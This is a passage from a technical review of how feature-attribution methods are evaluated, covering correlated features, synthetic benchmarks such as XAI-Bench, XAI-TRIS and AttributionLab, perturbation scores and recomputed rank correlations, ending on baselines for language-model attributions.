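The last column gives the number of standard deviations between 0, the average that replaces $x_1$, and the value of $x_1$ we would expect when $x_2=2$. At a correlation of 0.8, interventional filling relies on an input that rarely occurs, and a trained network may respond to it unpredictably. Conditional filling avoids such inputs, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it requires estimating conditional distributions, which is intractable except in special cases. Gaussian features are one of those cases, which makes them convenient for synthetic tests.

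We can also measure importance over the whole dataset, by dividing up the variance of the output:

| Definition | $\rho=0.2$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 3.92, 0.08 | 2.72, 1.28 |
| Variance lost if the feature is unavailable | 3.84, 0 | 1.44, 0 |

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports the same pair of values, 1.28 and 0, for a feature that its model ignores. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that the right definition depends on the goal. The definition in the last row suits someone deciding which features to collect, because it treats shared information as redundant. For interpreting a model, they prefer to divide the shared information among the features that carry it. Their formula gives the same numbers as conditional Shapley values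 in this two-feature example.

### What retraining can change

The function stayed the same in this example, but an experimenter who uses a trained network must retrain it at each correlation, and it may learn different weights each time. The mean squared difference between the models $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ is $2(1-\rho)$, which is 40% of the variance of $2x_1$ at a correlation of 0.2, 10% at 0.8 and 0.5% at 0.99. Training that penalises large weights favours $x_1+x_2$, because its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4.

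If the network switched to $x_1+x_2$, the interventional attributions at $(2,2)$ would change from $(4,0)$ to $(2,2)$, and each pair would be correct for the function the network computed at the time. A benchmark that took its ground truth from the labelling rule would count the second pair as an error.

Conditional Shapley values don't remove this problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when correlated features have equal effects on the target, conditional values rank them as inconsistently across equally good models as interventional values do. A simulation with tree models also found no benefit from using the conditional setting of a popular SHAP package, although that setting only approximates conditional Shapley values.

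### XAI-Bench, an early correlation sweep

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, raised the correlation from 0 to 0.99 under several labelling rules. Their collection of datasets, XAI-Bench, includes linear, piecewise constant and smooth nonlinear rules. To compute their "faithfulness" score, they replace one feature at a time according to its conditional distribution, record how much the output changes, and correlate these changes with the attributions.

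With the linear rule and independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. Scores generally fell as the correlation rose, and LIME's fell by up to about 90% at a correlation of 0.99. MAPLE, which fits a local model to similar training examples, had fairly steady scores on the two nonlinear kinds of dataset. The following results are for a neural network trained on smooth nonlinear data with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, and breakDown adds features greedily, one by one.

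| Method | Faithfulness | Correlation with conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.810 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.711 |
| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.530 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | −0.127 |

SHAPR's lead in the last column is expected because the ground truth there is the quantity it estimates. The definition also affects the faithfulness scores. For a linear model with two features, the interventional attribution of $x_1$ is proportional to $x_1$, while the change that the score measures is proportional to $x_1-\rho x_2$. Their correlation across the dataset is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 0.98 at $\rho=0.2$, 0.6 at 0.8 and 0.14 at 0.99. Even an exact interventional method should therefore score worse as the features become more correlated.

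The networks probably changed too, because at a correlation of 0.99 almost any weights with the right total predict the linear labels well. The faithfulness score uses the trained network's own outputs, so it doesn't penalize the method for a change in the network. But the points on the curve differ in the network's function as well as in the data.

Liu and colleagues also print the conditional covariance formula with a plus sign where the standard formula has a minus, apparently by mistake. If their code contains the same error, it would distort the ground truth for a nonlinear model, but not for a linear one, which needs only the conditional mean.

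### Tiles on white and smoothed noise

Clark and colleagues applied the same idea to images in XAI-TRIS, a benchmark with T-shaped and L-shaped tiles. They used three backgrounds: white noise with independent pixels, smoothed white noise, and greyscale photographs. The smoothing filter has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which gives pixels 10 apart a correlation of about 0.78. A network can therefore use the pixels beside a tile to estimate and subtract the noise under it, which makes those pixels suppressors.

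The benchmark has four labelling rules. The T and L tiles have fixed positions in the linear and multiplicative tasks. The tile adds to the background in the linear task and scales it in the multiplicative task. In the third task, the tile's position and rotation are random. In the XOR task, the label depends on how the brightness of two tiles compares. Each dataset has 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a fully connected network and a convolutional network, plus logistic regression for the linear task.

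They chose the strength of the tiles separately for most backgrounds so that the models would be accurate enough to explain. The table shows the tile's weight in the image, followed by the range of test accuracy across the models.

| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03; 87.9–90.1% | 0.02; 99.9–100% | 0.1; 86.2–93.9% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64; 85.8–100% | 0.04; 89.2–98.5% | 0.3; 91.2–91.3% |
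| Random position | 0.575; 88.9–100% | 0.375; 99.5–100% | 0.6; 92.0–99.9% |
| XOR | 0.1; 99.9–100% | 0.1; 100% | 0.2; 99.9–100% |

In the linear task, smoothing the noise raised accuracy by about ten points even though the tiles were fainter. The models had almost certainly learned something different. Averaging over a tile removes much of the white noise but little of the smooth noise, so with smooth noise they probably compared the tile with its surroundings. Clark and colleagues wanted to provoke this behaviour, but it means that the data, the tile strength and the model all changed together. The XOR task gives a cleaner comparison because the tile weight stayed at 0.1 and accuracy was nearly perfect with both kinds of noise.

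The main score measures how far one would have to move the attribution across the image to match the tiles. Clark and colleagues present these scores as box plots, and the pattern differs by background:

- With white noise, methods usually scored higher than with smoothed noise. Two extensions of Pattern to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did well on the linear and XOR tasks.
- With smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges in the image and ignores the model, beat nearly every attribution method on the XOR and random-position tasks.
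- With photographs, maps for the fully connected network tended to highlight the background, while the convolutional network fared better.

LIME did badly throughout, although it improved on a smaller version with images of 8 by 8 pixels.

Clark and colleagues attribute the drop with smoothed noise to suppressors. That is plausible, but if a feature counts as important when changing it changes the model's output, some of the credit given to the background would be correct. The Laplace filter succeeds because smooth noise has no sharp edges, so the outline of a tile stands out.

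### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, designed PatternLocal to give suppressors less credit. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a local linear model around the input, for example with LIME, to obtain the weights $w$.
2. Apply these weights to the training examples, which gives each one a local prediction $\tilde y=w^\top x$.
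3. Regress each feature on $\tilde y$, giving more weight to examples near the input.

With a regularisation constant $\lambda$ and centred data, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$a_j=\frac{\text{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

A feature now gets credit only if it varies with the local prediction in real data. A large weight is no longer enough.

Their example has two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a noise source $d$. The model receives $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$. A perfect model uses $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, where the suppressor $x_3$ removes the noise from $x_1$ and $x_2$. At the input $(2,1,1)$, the slopes of this product are $(2,1,-1)$. The noise cancels in the local prediction, $2x_1+x_2-x_3=2s_1+s_2$, so the prediction has zero covariance with $x_3$. If all three sources have variance 1, PatternLocal gives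 $(0.4,0.2,0)$.

This exact zero depends on how the regression weights nearby examples. The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but these shrink and change within a small neighbourhood. A narrower neighbourhood makes the explanation more local but gives the suppressor, $x_3$, some of its credit back. I calculate that the absolute credit for $x_3$ is 18% of that for $x_1$ with a Gaussian weighting of width 1 and 32% with a width of 0.5, compared with 50% under the plain gradient.

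On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and random-position tasks. With smoothed noise and random positions, it matched the edge filters or did worse. All the methods explained the same networks, so differences between models can't explain PatternLocal's lead over LIME. Tuning may account for some of it. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its maps on validation images with the true tiles, which users with real data don't have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient and DeepLIFT had none.

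A separate experiment on 8 by 8 images fixed the tile weight at 0.2 and varied the noise gradually:

$$\text{noise}=\beta\cdot\text{smoothed}+(1-\beta)\cdot\text{white}$$

As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 1 in the XOR task, every method got worse except PatternLocal, which stayed stable. This tests correlation better than the original benchmark because the tile weight didn't change, although each mixture still needed its own network. The amount of noise may also have varied, because an equal mixture of two kinds of noise with the same variance has only half that variance unless the experimenter rescales it. This would affect the middle of the sweep but not the comparison between its ends.

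PatternLocal's results were less consistent on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows the distance error, where lower is better.

| Method | All regions | Only regions scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 |

PatternLocal beat integrated gradients only after Gjølbye and colleagues discarded the regions with weaker attribution. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's remaining attribution fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients. The results for integrated gradients varied widely between images.

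### Separate controls for correlation and interaction

Real features are often correlated and also interact in the model, which makes a poor explanation hard to diagnose. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, therefore gave their synthetic data a separate control for each. The eight features are Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, and the signal is

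$$f(x)=\kappa\big(\sqrt{1-\tau}\,A(x)+\sqrt{\tau}\,H(x)\big)$$

Here $A$ is a sum of functions of single features, $H=x_1x_2+x_3x_4+0.8x_5x_6$ contains the interactions, and $\kappa$ fixes the overall scale. When the features are independent, $\tau$ is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions.

Selbæk and Hammer score an explanation by turning it into one curve per feature, adding up the curves, and measuring how much of the variance in the model's outputs the sum reproduces on new data. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, which score single inputs, they average the scores of inputs with similar feature values. They also test partial dependence plots (PDP), a form of interventional filling that sets one feature to each value in turn and averages the predictions over the dataset.

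The product $f(x)=x_1x_2$ shows why one control isn't enough. Its PDP curves are flat at every correlation, because each averages over the other feature, which has mean zero. The table compares them with the best possible sum of single-feature curves and with curves from exact interventional Shapley values.

| Correlation | Best possible sum | PDP | Shapley curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
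| 0.2 | 15% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 92% |

With independent features, PDP scores zero because no sum of single-feature curves could do better. At a correlation of 0.8, PDP still scores zero, even though the two features are so similar that $x_1x_2$ is close to a sum of squares, which single-feature curves can represent. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether PDP missed a better sum of curves or none existed.

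Selbæk and Hammer varied $\tau$ from 0 to 0.75 with independent features, then varied $\rho$ with $\tau$ fixed at 0.2. In each case they checked whether multiplying each PDP curve by its own fitted constant improved the score. They prove that, apart from sampling error, such scaling can't improve the score when the features are independent. The table shows the relative improvement as a percentage.

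| Design | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho=0$, all values of $\tau$ | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| $\rho=0.30$ | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| $\rho=0.60$ | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| $\rho=0.85$ | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

Stronger correlation produced an improvement but stronger interactions didn't, so the distortion in the curves comes from correlation. The effect also depends heavily on the model. At $\rho=0.85$, the unadjusted curves reproduced 91% of the variance for the random forest but only 54% for the neural network, although both learned from the same data. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without testing it, that PDP relies on unusual combinations of features, where trees stay within the range of values they learned and smoother models extrapolate. Each design had newly trained models,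 and the score compares the curves with those models' own outputs, so the models' prediction errors don't lower it.

The correlation and interaction-strength controls are not fully independent. The product of two strongly correlated features is nearly additive, so a fixed $\tau$ of 0.2 no longer means that interactions supply 20% of the variance. For a single pair at $\rho=0.85$, a sum of one curve per feature can capture 97% of the product's variance. Because the controls are varied one at a time, the results also can't establish whether strong correlation and strong interaction together are worse than either alone, which would require testing a grid of both.

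SHAP scored slightly worse than PDP on all five designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On 13 real datasets, it scored 0.096 better. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that which method scores better depends on whether the features are dependent. Their theory supports this, but the real datasets differ from the synthetic ones in many other ways, so the three correlated designs would test it more directly.

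Part of SHAP's advantage may also come from averaging its scores over similar inputs, which lets correlations in the data affect the curves. This step produces the whole difference in the product example. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's predictions in the same way, without any attributions. After refitting, this scored 0.781, below SHAP's 0.823 and PDP's 0.805. So averaging alone doesn't explain SHAP's advantage, but it could still have contributed.

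### Columns of pure noise

Another way to change the data is to add columns that have no relation to the label or to the other features. An attribution method should give these columns no credit if the model ignores them.

*AGOP-IxG* tests this on tables with 20 columns. In the linear and sparse tasks, 15 of the columns are noise, and in the interaction task, 14 are. The paper also proposes a method of the same name, which filters each gradient through the main directions of the gradients in the training set. The figures are the share of attribution that fell on noise columns.

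| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| DeepSHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Input times gradient | 30% | 46% | 54% |
| Equal scores for every column | 75% | 75% | 70% |

The networks may have learned to use the noise columns even though correlation played no part here. The labels contained random errors, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on the 4,000 training examples, well above their accuracy on new ones. They had therefore memorised wrong labels, and a column of random numbers helps a network do this because it helps identify individual examples. The paper accepts that noise columns may influence wrong predictions and excludes those predictions from the scores, but the noise may also influence correct predictions, since the same network makes both.

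If the networks use the noise, the low share of attribution that AGOP-IxG gives to the noise columns could be a fault. Its filter favours directions that affect the outputs across the training set, so it would hide a noise column that affects only a few predictions. An experimenter could check whether the networks use the noise by swapping only the noise columns between test examples. If the outputs changed, the ground truth would need to include the effect of the noise.

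## Choosing a score and testing the score itself

The share of attribution that falls on noise columns is one way to score a set of attributions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that identified more than 400 evaluation scores. The choice matters for ablations because one score can improve while another gets worse.

### One map, several scores

Take a row of eight pixels in which only the third and fourth matter, and each adds 1 to the output. A method finds both pixels, but it gives one of them the wrong sign and puts some attribution on the next two pixels:

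$$g=(0,0,1,1,0,0,0,0),\qquad a=(0,0,4,-2,1.5,0.5,0,0)$$

The overlap score (intersection over union) here compares the two strongest pixels with the two correct ones. With a ground truth of ones and zeros, AttributionLab's soft precision equals the share of attribution on the correct pixels, so its F1 score adds only recall. Cosine similarity, $a\cdot g/(\|a\|\,\|g\|)$, compares the attribution $a$ with the ground truth $g$ while ignoring their scale, and mean squared error is $\frac1d\sum_j(a_j-g_j)^2$.

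| Score | This map | Perfect map |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, ignoring signs | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap, highest signed values | 0.33 | 1 |
| Share on the correct pixels, ignoring signs | 0.75 | 1 |
| F1 after rescaling, ignoring signs | 0.89 | 1 |
| F1 after rescaling, positive attributions only | 0.57 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.30 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 2.56 | 0 |

Ignoring signs makes the largest difference here. It hides that the method got the direction wrong for one of the two relevant pixels.

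Thresholding hides the quarter of the attribution that fell on irrelevant pixels. It also makes the result depend on how many pixels the experimenter keeps. The overlap falls from 1 to 0.67 with three pixels and to 0.5 with four. Kim and colleagues found the same sensitivity in integrated gradients maps. When they moved from simple to complex rules, the overlap with relevant objects fell but the overlap with irrelevant objects stayed low, so they needed the share score to see where the attribution had gone.

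**Normalisation** hides the size of the attributions and can distort their proportions. Zhang and colleagues divide positive attributions by the largest positive one and negative attributions by the size of the most negative one. In the example, 4 becomes 1 and −2 becomes −1. If the fourth pixel had scored −0.02, it would also have become −1, because it is the only negative value. Faint negative noise can therefore end up as large as the strongest positive attribution. A single extreme value can also shrink all the others of the same sign. If a map covers exactly the 100 correct pixels but one of them scores ten times as high as the rest, recall is only 0.11 and F1 is 0.20, well below AttributionLab's pass mark of 0.5, even though the overlap and the share are both still perfect.

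Squared error without normalisation takes the size of the attributions into account, but it needs a ground truth in the units of the output. In the example, a blank map would have an error of 0.25, a tenth of the error of the map that found both pixels. Unnormalised error is reasonable for XAI-Units, where the ground truth is an amount of output, but it would make little sense in AttributionLab, where +1 and −1 only mark the direction of a pixel's influence.

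**Blurring** hides position errors. Kim and colleagues blurred each map before thresholding it. If we average every pixel in the example with its two neighbours, the 4 and the −2 partly cancel, and the highest value moves to the second pixel, which is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues instead smoothed the ground truth when they tested three methods that produce coarse maps: Grad-CAM; IBA, which adds noise to a hidden layer to find out which parts the network needs; and ExPerturb, which searches for a mask of fixed area that preserves the output. All three passed the test on positive attributions. Smoothing the ground truth is fairer to such methods, but the test then no longer checks whether they can tell coloured pixels from the background pixels scattered among them.

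Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which first rescales both maps to add up to 1:

$$\sum_j g_j\log\Big(\frac{g_j}{e_j+\epsilon}+\epsilon\Big)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also sets the penalty for missing a pixel that matters. If two pixels matter equally and a method assigns all attribution to one, the divergence is 6.2 with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and 13.1 with $\epsilon=10^{-12}$.

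On real images, people sometimes use an expert's outline in place of the ground truth. Akter et al. (2026) point out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that better overlap with a tumour shows only that the attribution map is in the right place, because an accurate classifier may not rely on the tumour.

### Scores that need no ground truth

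Perturbation scores avoid the need for outlines. *RISE* (2018) proposed the two most common ones, deletion (lower is better) and insertion (higher is better), as areas under the curve of the class probability. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, the area is roughly

$$\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Sensitivity-N comes from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In its strict form, the attributions of any $N$ features must add up to the change in output when the experimenter removes those features. When $N$ covers all the features, this is completeness. No method meets the strict condition for every $N$ on real networks, so, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes, experimenters draw random sets $S$ of $N$ features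 and calculate a correlation instead:

$$r_N=\text{corr}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}a_i,\;\;f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

The three-feature function from the start of this report, $x_1+\min(1,x_2+x_3)$ at $(2,1,3)$, shows how much these scores can miss. Every method ranked $x_1$ first, so deletion with zeros always produces the outputs 3, 1, 1 and 0, and all the methods tie. Sensitivity-N does separate them, but it unexpectedly favors input times gradient. That method's attributions, $(2,0,0)$, give a perfect correlation for $N=1$ and $N=2$, while integrated gradients reaches only 0.96. Correlation ignores constant shifts and scaling, and the sums for $(2,0,0)$ differ from the true changes only in those ways. At $N=3$, the strict condition would reveal that these attributions leave out a third of the output, but the correlation is undefined because there is only one set of three features.

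Perturbation scores can also contradict each other even when they are measured without error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which resembles insertion and measures how far the output falls when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness, which resembles deletion and measures how far it falls when they are removed. Suppose feature A alone gives an output of 0.6, B and C together give 1, and the model takes the larger value, so the output is 1 when all three are present.

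| Selected feature | Fall if only it remains (lower is better) | Fall if it is removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 |

A is better on sufficiency, and B is better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation is meant to show about the model, so anyone choosing a score has to justify it by how the explanation will be used.

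### The score has a baseline too

The deletion score is computed by replacing pixels, and the choice of replacement can determine which method ranks first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement.

They trace the problem to linear models. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal when features are replaced with zeros. They derive that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when uniform noise is added instead. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear output by the feature's weight times its value, whereas adding noise changes it by an amount that depends on the weight but not the value. A feature with weight 1 and value 6 therefore matters more than one with weight 3 and value 1 when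 features are set to zero, but less when noise is added.

The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 baselines, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of quality. Insertion starts from an image consisting only of the baseline, and 80% of its score came from images far from anything in training. They suggest insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly restore a normal-looking image. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the original. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason and adds that insertion favours spread-out maps.

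Both scores are still used despite these problems. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts one from the other to compare methods and optimises attributions for the same two areas. A method designed this way has an advantage on the combined score, whether or not its maps are correct.

### AttributionLab's test of the scores

In a controlled environment, an experimenter can rank attribution methods twice, once by a perturbation score and once by agreement with the ground truth. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and there are $n$ methods, it is

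$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues did this for eight methods on the colour-counting task, with and without the extra channels that make unfamiliar colours disturb the counts. The perturbation scores replaced pixels with black, which is such a colour. They report these correlations:

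| Unseen-data effect | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Off | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

They conclude that the unseen-data effect makes perturbation scores unreliable. Taken at face value, the figures support this. They also imply that the effect is not the only cause, because no correlation reaches 1 even without it.

The softmax is one likely cause of the remaining disagreement. Suppose an image has 500 red pixels and 450 green ones, and black behaves like background. Deleting 60 red pixels lowers the probability of red from almost 1 to almost 0. A map that marks only those 60 lowers the probability as fast as a map that marks all 500, but its recall for the winning colour is 0.12. Insertion needs even fewer pixels, since five red ones on an empty canvas already give red a probability of 0.98. The deletion and insertion scores would therefore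 disagree with F1 even if no altered image confused the network.

### The printed ranks give different correlations

The appendix lists the ranks behind these figures. Each cell shows the rank with the effect on, then the rank with the effect off.

| Method | F1 | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 |
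| LIME | 1 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| ExPerturb | 4 / 7 | 6 / 8 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 8 |
| Occlusion | 6 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 / 3 | 8 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
| IBA | 2 / 8 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 8 | 7 / 7 |

For insertion with the effect on, the squared differences add up to 114, so the correlation is $1-684/504=-0.36$, not the published 0.02. Deletion comes to −0.19 instead of 0.47, and Sensitivity-N to 0.02 instead of 0.65. With the effect off, the ranks give 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 instead of 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. Either the ranks or the published correlations must be wrong, and the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

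The recomputed values still improve when the effect is off, and by more than the published ones. But the ground truth also changed. According to the captions, the F1 ranks use only the pixels of the winning colour when the effect is on, and the pixels of all four colours when it is off. IBA, which gives only positive attributions, fell from second place to last. The deletion ranks are identical in both conditions, so any change in deletion's correlation must come from the F1 ranks.

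Combining each set of F1 ranks with each set of perturbation ranks separates the two changes:

| F1 ranks | Perturbation ranks | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on, winning colour | Effect on | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Effect on, winning colour | Effect off | −0.40 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Effect off, all colours | Effect on | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Effect off, all colours | Effect off | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

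Replacing the perturbation ranks makes little difference, except for insertion in the lower half of the table. Replacing the F1 ranks changes every correlation by at least 0.38. If the printed ranks are right, most of the apparent improvement comes from the change in the F1 ranks. The network could account for some of that change, since the attribution maps may also have changed, but the choice of ground truth is an obvious alternative explanation.

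The appendix weakens the comparison further. It is inconsistent about whether the effect was really off, as it is about the network's construction, and it reports that the correlations "do not show significant improvement". It also describes insertion as adding pixels in ascending order of attribution, so the least important pixels would go in first if the code does the same.

The comparison also covers only eight methods. Two unrelated rankings of eight items have a correlation beyond ±0.74 about 5% of the time, so 0.81 is the only published value clearly different from zero. Swapping integrated gradients and IBA in the deletion ranking would change its correlation with the first set of F1 ranks from −0.19 to 0.64.

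Picard and colleagues' results also support the general concern about unseen data, but AttributionLab's correlations can't measure how much the effect contributes. A better test would fix one set of attribution maps and one ground truth, set only the random connections to zero, and recalculate the perturbation scores. The maps wouldn't need to come from attribution methods, since an experimenter could make hundreds by damaging the ground truth in known ways, such as flipping signs, moving patches or adding noise, and check whether each score falls as the damage increases.

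### Near-perfect agreement when counting white pixels

Zhang and colleagues found much better agreement in AttributionLab's black-and-white environment, where the network outputs the number of white pixels modulo 30. The correlations were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. Recalculating from the printed ranks gives these same values, so a different correlation formula can't explain the discrepancy in the colour environment.

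Black is the normal background in these images, so replacing pixels with black creates nothing unfamiliar. But Zhang and colleagues also changed the scores, because the ordinary versions don't work with this network, where removing 30 white pixels returns the output to its original value. They altered one more pixel at each step and counted the step as correct if the output changed. The output changes exactly when the pixel is white, so, as they acknowledge, the number of correct steps equals the number of white pixels altered so far. The adapted scores thus measure how well a map separates white pixels from black ones. F1 measures almost the same thing, since the ground truth is 1 for exactly the white pixels, so close agreement was to be expected.

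The list of 11 entries also made agreement easier because it includes random and constant maps and counts integrated gradients twice, with two baselines that are identical here. LRP, DeepSHAP and both versions of integrated gradients tie for the best insertion score, 0.9754. The arbitrary order of these four accounts for nearly all of the gap between insertion's 0.94 and a perfect 1.

### Testing scores with class activation maps

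*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tests a different group of scores on class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. It runs ten attribution methods on four networks with about 99% accuracy, using its images of shapes on cluttered *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, and measures each map's cosine similarity to the shape. It then checks how well scores that don't use the ground truth correlate with this similarity.

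Several of those scores combine simpler ones:

- **Average Drop** multiplies each pixel by its value in the map, between 0 and 1, and measures the relative fall in the class probability. Lower is better.
- **Complexity** is the average value of the map. Lower is better.
- **Coherency** is the correlation between the map and a second map calculated from the masked image. Higher is better.
- **ROAD** removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and averages the difference in class probability. It fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to reduce the unseen-data effect. Higher is better.

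ADCC is the harmonic mean of Coherency, 1 − Complexity and 1 − Average Drop. The study proposes ARCC, which uses ROAD in place of the last term:

$$\text{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

Before using the synthetic images, the study scored some deliberately useless maps on 1,000 photographs. One of them, HalfCAM, sets every pixel to 0.5 except one at 0 and one at 1. It scored well on both Average Drop and ADCC. Masking with this map only dims the image, so the prediction may hardly change. If Average Drop is 0 and Coherency is 1, ADCC is $3/(1+2+1)=0.75$ for a map that contains no information. The useless maps scored low on ROAD and ARCC, because removing pixels in an arbitrary order has about the same effect as removing them in the reverse order.

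On the synthetic images, ARCC had the highest correlation with the ground truth. On FunnyBirds, where the reference was that benchmark's own combined score, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average Drop did worst on both, although researchers use it widely. This is useful evidence against Average Drop, since it failed with two different references and with the useless maps. (The text describes the correlations as Pearson's, but the caption of the results names both Pearson's and Spearman's.)

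The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker. Like insertion and deletion, ROAD depends only on the ranking of the pixels. In one example, raising every value of a map to the power of 1/8 left ROAD at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63, because the transformed map highlighted much more of the image. The study presents this sensitivity as an advantage, and it is one on the study's own dataset because the correct region is a single shape that is often very small.

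ARCC would penalise a correct map if the network used most of the image. With perfect Coherency and ROAD, a map that covers 5% of the image scores 0.98, while one that covers 80% scores 0.43. The synthetic dataset couldn't reveal this problem because none of its classes depends on a large region. Adding such classes would show whether maps get high ARCC scores for being correct or just for being small.

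The same preference affects how the study evaluates RefineCAM, its method for sharpening maps. RefineCAM multiplies maps from several layers, so a pixel stays bright only if all of them highlight it. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, this raised ARCC on three of the four networks, for example from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18. But multiplication tends to shrink the highlighted area, which improves the Complexity term even if the map is no more accurate. Comparing the maps' cosine similarity to the synthetic dataset's ground truth before and after refinement would show whether ARCC rose because the maps became more accurate or only because they became smaller.

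## Planting known cues in text and language models

Text needs a different design from images and tables. A language model splits its input into tokens and looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers, for each token. Gradient methods compute a slope for every number in an embedding and then must combine the slopes into one score per token.

### No blank word and no halfway point

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline embedding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that a black image contains no information, but the padding token, which is used to make texts the same length, may carry some. Its embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to some words and far from others. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, though they acknowledge it isn't a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding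 of zeros represents a word with no importance.

Models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks, have a mask token that stands for a missing word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) fed a model baselines made only of masks or only of padding. For 100-token baselines, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding, so only the masks came near the recommended score of zero. But most current language models generate text from left to right and have no mask token. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), such models never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information.

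The straight path used by integrated gradients is also a problem for text, because it runs between two embeddings through points that usually aren't words, as *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes. Suppose "cat" is $(2,0)$, the baseline is $(0,2)$ and "dog" is $(1,1.1)$. The midpoint between "cat" and the baseline, $(1,1)$, isn't a word, but it is very close to "dog", so the attribution of "cat" would partly reflect the model's response to "dog".

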